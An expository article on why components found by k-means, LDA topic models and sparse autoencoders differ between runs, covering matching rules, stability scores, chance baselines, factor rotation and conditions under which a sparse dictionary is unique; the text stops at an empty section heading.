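# Instability of discovered latent structure across random seeds, samples and model sizes

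## Components found by algorithms, and what can change between runs

Unsupervised learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for structure in unlabelled data. Its methods return components, such as groups of similar points, themes in an archive, or directions in a neural network's internal activity. Researchers inspect and name the components, and often treat them as discoveries. Most of these methods involve some randomness, so a second run (another complete fit of the same method) may return different components.

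The components can differ greatly between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a language model's activity into readable parts, on the same activations of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and shared about 30% of their components. This much variation makes it harder to use the components as some researchers had hoped, as a full inventory of what a model represents that could be used to check whether it would ever lie.

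Three methods supply most of the evidence on the problem, and chance enters each of them at a different place.

### k-means clustering

The k-means algorithm takes a set of $n$ points, each a list of numbers, and a number of clusters $K$ that the analyst chooses. It returns $K$ centres and assigns every point to one of them; the points that share a centre form a cluster. The quantity it tries to minimise, as von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, writes it, is the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

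$$Q(c_1,\dots,c_K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert X_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

The algorithm begins with $K$ provisional centres, often chosen at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase $Q$, but the result may be only a local optimum, an arrangement that the two steps cannot improve even though a better one exists.

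The clusters an algorithm finds can depend on its starting centres. For four points on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, a search for two clusters ends with {1, 2} and {9, 10} whichever two points serve as starting centres. A search for three clusters can end in different ways. Starting centres at 1, 2 and 9 lead to {1}, {2} and {9, 10}, while starting centres at 1, 9 and 10 lead to {1, 2}, {9} and {10}. Both solutions have $Q = 0.125$, the best possible value, so the objective gives no reason to prefer either. An analyst who saw only the second of these runs might still try to explain why 9 and 10 belong in separate clusters.

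### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Topic models group documents much as clustering groups points, except that a document can belong to several groups at once. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, LDA. It takes a collection of documents, reduced to word counts because the model ignores word order, and a number of topics that the analyst fixes in advance. It returns a set of topics and the proportions in which each document mixes them. A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. For example, a genetics topic gives high probability to "dna" and "genome" and very little to "tax".

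Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, discusses an article on how many genes an organism needs to survive, which combines vocabulary from genetics, evolutionary biology and data analysis. A 100-topic model fitted to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* described that article with only a handful of topics, and the most probable words in those topics were recognisably about those subjects.

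Behind the model stands an imaginary recipe for writing. For each document, draw a set of topic proportions $\theta$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, the source of the method's name. Then, for each word position, draw a topic $z$ according to those proportions and draw a word from that topic. Under this recipe the probability of a document with words $w_1,\dots,w_N$ is

$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid\alpha,\beta)=\int p(\theta\mid\alpha)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{z_n}p(z_n\mid\theta)\,p(w_n\mid z_n,\beta)\;d\theta$$

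where $\beta$ holds the word probabilities of all the topics and $\alpha$ governs how evenly documents mix them. Fitting runs the recipe in reverse: it looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed collection as probable as possible. No practical method computes this probability exactly, so software approximates. Variational methods replace it with a simpler lower bound and climb that bound from a starting guess. Gibbs sampling gives every word in the collection a provisional topic and then redraws those assignments over and over. The surface to climb has local maxima, for instance where several topics are identical, and Blei and colleagues steered away from them by starting each topic from the words of five documents.

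People choose the names of topics. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to about 16,000 Associated Press articles and labelled one of them "Education". Its fifteen most probable words include "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders of the 1980s, "Manigat" and "Namphy". The label fits most of the list but not all of it. In a footnote, they disclaim any "epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words, but later users of the method have not always been as cautious.

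### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the newest of the three, and its data come from inside another model. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers, the activations. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. Under this hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE is meant to find those directions.

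It takes a large collection of activation vectors $x$ and a width $n$, usually many times the length of $x$. An encoder converts each $x$ into $n$ feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

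where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is one such direction together with the encoder unit that decides when it is active, and the full list of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared error is the reconstruction loss. The penalty on total activation, whose weight $\lambda$ the analyst tunes, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, but it also shrinks entries that should stay large. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero, so training needs only the reconstruction loss. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

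Sixteen million features are too many to name by hand, so researchers now commonly use another language model to describe them. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B forty examples of text for each feature and had it write a short description. They then scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature would be active.

### Seed, sample and size

Two runs of any of these methods can differ in three respects.

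| Method | Seed | Sample | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Starting centres | Which points | Number of clusters |
| LDA | Starting topic assignments; with Gibbs sampling, every later redraw too | Which documents | Number of topics |
| SAE | Starting weights; in some set-ups, the order or choice of data | Which text supplies the activations, and how much | Width of the dictionary; size of the network under study |

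Changing only the seed is the cleanest test, because the data stay the same and any disagreement between runs must come from the method. In *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020) point out that repeated runs of LDA on the same texts with the same settings give different topics, and they say practitioners often neglect this.

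The seed controls different things in different studies. In the experiment on Llama, it set only the starting weights, and both SAEs received the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) let the seed determine both the starting weights and the text samples for training and evaluation. Their figures therefore mix two sources of variation and can't be compared directly with figures from varying the starting weights alone.

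The effect of the sample is harder to isolate, so von Luxburg considers two idealised cases. If k-means always found the best possible centres, two runs could disagree only because their samples differed, and with unlimited data only the starting centres could matter. In her example of the sampling effect, an analyst tries to divide four clusters into two groups. A horizontal cut and a vertical cut are about equally good, so small accidents of the sample determine which one k-means returns. Analysts rarely have a second sample, so they have to approximate one by leaving out some of the points or adding noise to them. Too much disturbance destroys the structure, while too little makes the runs agree trivially.

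Changing the number of components differs from changing the seed or the sample because it alters what the analyst has asked for. A run with 50 topics and a run with 100 cannot match one to one, since at least half of the larger set will have no counterpart. It makes more sense to check whether the components of the smaller run survive, split or vanish in the larger one. With SAEs, the network under study can also vary in size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at the same $k$, so a fixed width is more restrictive for a large model than for a small one.

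### Stability, recovery and usefulness

Stability is the degree to which separate runs return the same components. Researchers can measure it by rerunning the method, without knowing the true components. Recovery is the degree to which the components found match the true ones. Measuring it requires knowing the true components, which in practice mostly means using artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, generates activations from known directions so that researchers can count how many distinct ones an SAE has found. Usefulness is performance at some task, such as reconstructing activations, classifying texts or editing a model's behaviour.

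A good reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right components. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct width and the correct number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most common, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, so recovery is possible in principle, but another type, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

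An SAE can also be useful even if its features are unstable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with between 5 million and 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained with 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference. But under a strict matching rule, only 2% of the features of a BatchTopK SAE reappeared in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper shows as examples (from a ReLU SAE), the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. If they did, the low match rates come from the change of data alone, and changing the seed as well would probably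 reduce them further.

An algorithm can also give stable results without recovering the true clusters. For example, if two of three clusters lie close together, k-means with $K=2$ can merge those two on every run.

If the goal is only a compact description of the data, which is all Blei and colleagues claimed for their topics, differences between runs don't matter as long as the descriptions work equally well. A claim of discovery is stronger, because it implies that the component existed before the algorithm ran and that another competent search should be able to find it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) quantify this expectation for each SAE feature as the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained SAE.

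The probability that a component recurs across runs is hard to interpret as evidence that the method discovered it. A component with a low probability may be an accident of one run. It may also be real but minor, one of many such components for which the dictionary has too few places. Or the data may lack identifiability, meaning that they permit several equally good decompositions and each run finds one of them. A high probability is also ambiguous, because every run shares the method's assumptions and can repeat the same mistake.

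## How components from two runs are matched and compared

Before researchers can say whether a component recurs, they have to decide which component of the other run to compare it with. They cannot rely on its position in the output, because the methods return components in no fixed order. The cluster labeled 1 in one run of k-means may be labeled 3 in the next. Paulo and Belrose point out that the same is true of SAEs, since shuffling the rows of the encoder and reordering the columns of the decoder correspondingly gives an SAE that computes the same function with the same features. Comparing the two copies position by position would nevertheless show almost no resemblance. Most stability scores therefore begin with matching, the pairing of components from two runs.

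### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

For SAEs, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose that runs A and B return three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

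Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B. In an example with three features per run, A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 is left unmatched. The average cosine similarity is 0.86, and all three matches pass a threshold of 0.7. Matching from run B to run A instead lowers the average to 0.69, and only two of the three matches pass, because B2's nearest neighbour is A3, with a similarity of 0.40.

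One-to-one matching allows each feature a single partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Three features allow only six pairings, but a real dictionary allows far too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It works with costs, here 1 minus the cosine, and relies on the fact that subtracting the same amount from every cost in a row or column lowers the total cost of every complete pairing by that amount, so the best pairing stays the best. The steps for the example are as follows.

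1. Subtract from each row its smallest cost. Every feature of run A now has a zero at its nearest neighbour: A1 and A2 at B1, A3 at B3.
2. Subtract from each column its smallest remaining cost. Column B2 drops by 0.32, which gives A3 a second zero there.
3. Look for a complete pairing that uses only zeros. None exists yet, because A1 and A2 both have their only zero at B1. Moving A1 to B2 would cost 0.43, and moving A2 there would cost 0.28.
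4. Subtract the smaller amount, 0.28, from rows A1 and A2, and add it to column B1 so that no cost becomes negative. A2 now has a zero at B2, and the pairing A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 uses only zeros.

Larger tables need more rounds of the last two steps. The chosen pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.72, so the average is 0.66 and two of the three pass. A2 fails even though B1 points in nearly the same direction. It should count as matched if the question is whether run B contains a similar component, but not if the question is whether the two dictionaries correspond entry by entry.

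One-to-one matching is slow, since its running time can grow with the cube of the number of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single comparison of two dictionaries with 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

On real SAEs, the choice of rule usually matters much less than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the great majority of features had the same cosine under both rules. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest-neighbour matching because it takes less computation and evaluates each feature separately. When they repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched features were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

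Some researchers add conditions. Paulo and Belrose compute one matching from the decoder and another from the encoder, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) requires that two features be each other's nearest neighbour, which in the example would keep A1–B1 and A3–B3. Between seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features met this condition at a threshold of 0.7. Since the other two rules agree closely, the figure is probably low mostly because of the SAEs themselves, not the stricter rule.

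### Scores for clusters

Two clusterings of the same points need no matching if the score counts pairs of points. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the clusterings agree, either by putting both points in one cluster or by separating them. With many small clusters, though, almost any two clusterings separate most pairs, so unrelated clusterings can score well. The adjusted Rand index, which Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters*, credit to Hubert and Arabie (1985), corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

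$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(S_A+S_B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_A\,S_B}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of pairs that runs A and B each put in the same cluster, and $S$ is the number that both put in the same cluster. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The earlier example of k-means on the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 shows the difference. One run returned {1}, {2} and {9, 10}, and the other returned {1, 2}, {9} and {10}. Four of the six pairs are separated in both runs, so the plain Rand index is a fairly high 0.67. But no pair is together in both runs, so $S=0$, $E=1/6$ and the adjusted index is −0.2, which is worse than chance.

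The adjusted Rand index gives one number for the agreement between two whole clusterings. To find out which clusters recur, researchers use the Jaccard index. It is the number of points two clusters share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them, so the clusters {9, 10} and {9} score 0.5. If the runs used different samples, only the points present in both can count towards either score.

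### Scores for topics

The Jaccard index also works for topics, applied to their lists of most probable words. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, note that two top-ten lists that differ by a single word score only 9/11, or 0.82. The index ignores order, so two lists with the same ten words in opposite orders score 1.

They recommend rank-biased overlap instead, which gives more weight to the top of the list. With $X_i$ for the number of words that the first $i$ places of both lists share, and $d$ for the length of the lists, it is

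$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{X_d}{d}\,p^d+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{X_i}{i}\,p^i$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first places. Mantyla and colleagues use 0.9, which gives the reversed lists a score of 0.51. With this value, two lists score 0.96 if they differ only in the tenth word and 0.73 if they differ only in the first, while the Jaccard index is 0.82 in both cases.

Both scores ignore everything below the tenth word. The Jensen-Shannon distance uses the whole vocabulary. If two topics give word $w$ the probabilities $p_w$ and $q_w$, with average $m_w$, the distance is

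$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_w p_w\log_2\frac{p_w}{m_w}+\tfrac12\sum_w q_w\log_2\frac{q_w}{m_w}}$$

It is 0 for identical topics and 1 for topics with no words in common, so here a low value means agreement. Two topics are 0.71 apart if half of their probability is distributed identically and the other half falls on words they don't share.

### Scores for dictionaries

Two averages are common for SAEs. Mean maximum cosine similarity is the average that nearest-neighbour matching produces, 0.86 in the example above. The pairwise mean correlation coefficient, which Song and colleagues propose as a standard measure, is the average under one-to-one matching:

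$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac1n\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder directions, $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings, and $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary. In the example the score is 0.66. Despite its name, the score averages cosines, not correlations between activations. The absolute value treats opposite directions as identical, which suits methods whose components have no fixed sign. It slightly overstates similarity for SAEs whose activations cannot be negative, because they cannot use a direction in place of its opposite.

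### Averages and thresholds

Two sets of matched pairs can have the same average similarity but quite different shares above a threshold. If ten pairs all have a cosine of 0.65, none passes a threshold of 0.7. If five have a cosine of 1 and five have 0.3, the average is still 0.65, but half pass.

For trained SAEs too, the choice of score can change which training recipe appears more stable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared three seeds under several recipes. With a penalty on large weights, the mean maximum cosine was 0.51, and 7% of features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. Without the penalty, but with a decoder that starts as a copy of the encoder and keeps its directions at unit length, the mean was 0.48, but 48% of features had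 such a neighbour. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the first recipe again scored higher, with 4.9% of features shared compared with 1.7% for the second.

One-to-one matching also needs a threshold because it gives every feature a partner, even when no suitable one exists. In the data-budget experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner for 67% of the features of the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, but the average decoder cosine of the matched pairs was only 0.45, below the 0.7 that the strict rule requires. One pair of moderately similar features from a ReLU SAE should not count as a recurrence, because a language model described one feature as responding to medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other as responding to mathematical expressions and code.

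The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is a convention, and it allows matched features to be up to about 46 degrees apart. Some evidence suggests that it is in a reasonable range. Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs fall into two groups, close counterparts and largely unrelated features. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. These results do not show that 0.7 is better than, say, 0.6. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell but the ranking of the SAE types did not change, so comparisons between methods are safer than any single percentage.

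It is best to report more than one number. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, gives the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Song and colleagues also break their average down by how often features are active, because a good overall score can hide instability among rare features. In one TopK SAE, the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

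### What chance alone would give

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of around $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, but nearest-neighbour matching picks the highest cosine among $n$ candidates, which is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$ (a slight overestimate). For 16,384 random directions, this gives 0.16 in 768 dimensions and 0.39 in 128. A mean maximum cosine of 0.3 would therefore be well above chance in 768 dimensions but no evidence of agreement in 128. Scores need to be compared with a null baseline, the value they take when there is no structure to find.

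*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares every stability score with the value that random dictionaries get on the same score. When training used limited computation and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity, which measures whether two seeds found the same directions, was still within 1.5% of the random value. If random dictionaries scored 0.300, for example, the trained ones would score less than 0.305.

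A sparse code can reconstruct much of the data even from arbitrary directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on AlphaEarth, a set of vectors that summarise satellite data. A dictionary of 1,024 random directions, frozen during training and with 16 active at a time, explained 78% of the variance. Using the same 16 directions for every input explained at most 70%, which the first 16 principal components achieved. Trained sparse autoencoders did better than both.

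Longer training makes decoders from different runs more similar. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked SAEs trained on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the mean maximum cosine between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. That is 2.44 times the random value, so the random value was about 0.30.

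Each score needs its own chance baseline. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares dictionaries from five seeds, trained on a network that predicts deaths in hospital. The average cosine was 0.735 for decoder directions and 0.731 for the time courses of matched features, but the random values were 0.029 and 0.398. If the scores are rescaled like the adjusted Rand index, so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, they become 0.73 and 0.55.

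Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so one odd run lowers four scores. The workshop paper therefore treats the pairs as dependent. Treating them as ten independent measurements would make the average look more certain than it is.

Some studies use a null other than random directions. Akhanli and Hennig calibrate their clustering scores against random clusterings of the same data, which keeps the shape of the data in the comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, a far smaller share of features was stable in these SAEs than in SAEs trained on the real GPT-2. The random-weight network is a more demanding control than random directions, because SAEs trained on it show any agreement that the training procedure produces by itself.

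Two runs can score higher than a random dictionary without having found the same structure in the data, because shared starting values or uncentred data can also raise the score. Liu found another misleadingly high score when the training procedure restarted features that had stopped being active. The score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would have looked like excellent agreement if training had stopped there, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

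### Similar directions with different activity

The scores for SAEs described so far compare weights. But researchers interpret a feature mainly by the inputs that activate it, and those depend on the encoder, including a bias that sets how strong the signal must be. Suppose two features have identical encoder weights and identical decoder directions, but one activates when the signal exceeds 1 and the other when it exceeds 3. If the signal is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the first is active on 75% of inputs and the second on 25%. Every cosine between them is 1, so even the strict rule counts them as the same feature, yet the Jaccard index of the inputs that activate them is only one third. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because only the $k$ strongest features are active on each input.

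Matched features can have similar decoder directions but less similar activations. In the clinical study, matched features with an average decoder cosine of 0.735 had a correlation of only 0.361 between their activation energies, against a random value of 0.083. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this gap on artificial data. They use MCC to mean the correlation between activations, whereas Song and colleagues use it to mean an average of cosines. In the easiest setting, a ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Choi and colleagues then kept the dictionary fixed and computed the best activations for each input separately. This raised the correlation to 0.98, which showed that most of the error had come from the encoder. With three times as many true features,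 the cosine was 0.78 and the correlation 0.56. Recomputing the activations raised the correlation only to 0.67, because many of the directions were wrong too.

To test for this, researchers can run both SAEs on the same held-out inputs and compare the activations of each matched pair, or compare the effects of removing each feature. In the workshop paper, longer training improved agreement between decoders, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar decoders even though a researcher who looked at what activates their features would describe some of the matched pairs differently.

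## Why the same data can support several equally good decompositions

Two runs on the same data can return different components because several solutions fit the data equally well, as in the k-means example with the points 1, 2, 9 and 10. This is called non-identifiability. Even when one solution is best, runs can differ because the search can stop at a local optimum before reaching it.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a small example of an SAE stuck at a local optimum. The data contain two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which almost never occur together. The SAE also has two features but can use only one at a time. If its first feature is active on both kinds of input and its second is never active, the SAE can do no better than reconstruct every input as the average, (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of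 0.5 on each. Using a separate feature for each kind of input would reduce the error to zero, but training cannot get there in small steps because, after any slight change to the weights, the first feature is still the stronger one on both inputs and the second stays unused. Other starting weights could lead directly to the better solution.

Running the method many times and keeping the run with the lowest loss helps with local optima but not with non-identifiability, where the competing solutions have the same loss. Nearly equal final losses across runs therefore suggest non-identifiability, but they don't prove it, because a large model can have many local optima that are almost equally good.

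Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations will converge to the same features as one trained on all of them as the data grow, if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective. The loss on each sample must approach the loss on the whole distribution. Each run must approach the best solution for its sample. All the best solutions for the whole distribution must contain the same features, apart from their order. Collecting more data alone does not guarantee the last two conditions.

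### Rotation in factor analysis

The oldest example of non-identifiability comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain many measured variables by a few unobserved factors. In the simplest form, $X = LF$, where $F$ holds each person's values on the factors and $L$ holds the loadings, which express how strongly each variable depends on each factor. For any invertible matrix $R$,

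$$X = LF = (LR)(R^{-1}F)$$

so the loadings $LR$ with the factors $R^{-1}F$ reproduce the data exactly as well.

Suppose students take two language tests and two mathematics tests, and two uncorrelated factors with variance 1 lie behind the scores. Turning the factors by 45 degrees changes the loadings as follows:

| | Original factor 1 | Original factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
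| Each language test | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Each mathematics test | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The covariance that the factors imply between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For the two language tests it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64 before the rotation and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 after. For a language test and a mathematics test it is 0 before and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 after. An analyst would probably name the original factors linguistic and mathematical ability, and the rotated ones general ability and a relative strength in mathematics. These are different theories of what the tests measure, but they imply the same covariances, so an analyst cannot use the covariances to choose between them.

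If the factors are Gaussian, every rotation of them fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace this general result to Anderson and Rubin (1956). It means that no amount of data can single out one set of Gaussian factors.

Software can hide the problem by adopting a convention. Principal components analysis, for example, returns directions in order of how much variance they account for. But both factors in the example account for the same amount, so chance variation in the sample would determine the directions, and two samples of students could give factors at quite different angles.

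### How sparsity can remove the freedom

In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most zeros. In the example, half of the original loadings are zero and none of the rotated ones are. Varimax, the most popular rotation method, makes the squared loadings within factors as uneven as possible. Here that means maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings, which is 1.64 for the original factors and 0.82 for the rotated ones.

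Textbooks usually recommend rotating factors to make them easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that these rotations can also recover the true factors. A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian factors is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and Maxwell's theorem shows that no other distribution of independent variables has this property. If each factor is zero for most people, the points form streaks along the axes, and a wrong rotation tilts the streaks away from the axes.

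Varimax needs factors with a kurtosis above 3, the Gaussian value. Kurtosis is the fourth moment around the mean divided by the squared variance. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with finite moments that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. If the factors are also independent, Varimax identifies them in the limit of unlimited data, except for their order and signs. In 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the principal components showed slanted streaks, and Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

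This argument covers rotations, which keep the number of factors fixed. An SAE usually has more features than its data have dimensions, which allows other solutions. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations that are never negative. An SAE with three features, pointing along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), can reconstruct every combination of the two exactly, even though it contains neither true direction. For instance, it reconstructs (1, 0) from equal amounts of its first two features. It never needs more than two active features, the same maximum as the true dictionary, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with $k=2$ would not favour the true dictionary. A penalty on total activation would favour it, but only if the true features seldom occur together.

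Tang and colleagues show that, in an approximation where features occur one at a time, the equations for zero loss have many solutions whenever the SAE has more features than the data does. In a test with four known directions, an SAE reached almost zero loss although its features matched none of them.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparsity can nevertheless determine a dictionary that has more directions than dimensions. Write $D$ for a dictionary of $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, and suppose that every data point is $x = Dz$, where at most $k$ of the activations in $z$ are nonzero. The theorem requires the spark condition:

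$$Dz_1 = Dz_2 \;\Rightarrow\; z_1 = z_2 \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z_1, z_2$$

The condition requires that two different sparse sets of activations never produce the same point. When $n$ is at least $2k$, any $2k$ directions must therefore be linearly independent, so the data must have at least $2k$ dimensions. The three-feature dictionary above violates the condition because two of its directions are opposites.

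Under the theorem, there are $N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$ sparse vectors $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with the following property. For every dictionary $D$ that satisfies the spark condition, if another dictionary $B$ of the same size also reproduces the data exactly, with $Dz_i = Bb_i$ and $k$-sparse $b_i$, then

$$D = BP\Lambda, \qquad b_i = P\Lambda z_i$$

where $P$ only reorders the features and $\Lambda$ only rescales them. Any method that reconstructs such data exactly with $k$ active features must therefore find the original dictionary.

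The reason is easiest to see when $k=1$. Every data point lies on a line through the origin along one of the $n$ directions, and a dictionary with $n$ directions has to cover all $n$ lines. When $k=2$, the points that use features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and the points that use features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in the line along feature 1. If another dictionary reproduces enough of these points, it must reproduce both planes, so it must contain the line where they meet.

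The data requirement grows quickly because $\binom{n}{k}$ counts every combination of $k$ features. For 16 features with three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so the formula gives 940,800 samples. Hillar and Sommer also prove a version with random activations, which needs only $k+1$ samples of each combination, or 2,240 in total here. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that 16 well-chosen combinations can suffice, though with more samples of each.

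Song and colleagues tested SAEs on data of exactly this size, with 16 random directions in eight dimensions and 50,000 samples, or about 89 per combination. The TopK SAE, given the correct width and $k$, learned directions with an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. A rough calculation gives a score of about 0.6 for random directions matched in the same way in so few dimensions, so the standard SAE recovered very little of the dictionary, even though the data determined it.

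SAEs trained on real language models are much further from the conditions of the theorem:

- Their reconstructions are not exact. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that small errors displace the directions only in proportion, but above a certain size the guarantee fails. They give an example in which a dictionary replaces two true directions with their average, just as the stuck SAE did at the start of this section.
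- The data cannot cover the combinations. With 4,096 features and $k=40$, there are about $10^{96}$ of them, and a typical training set has less than $10^{10}$ tokens.
- Nobody knows the true number of features. If the SAE has too many, Garfinkle and Hillar can still guarantee part of the dictionary, but in their simplest design each surplus feature can cost the guarantee for $k-1$ true ones.
- The spark condition is infeasible to check for a large dictionary, and trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite directions, which come close to violating it.

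The dictionaries of real SAEs could still be unique, because these conditions are sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer point out that experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require. They also leave open whether training converges to the unique solution when there is one.

### Undetermined activations in a stable dictionary

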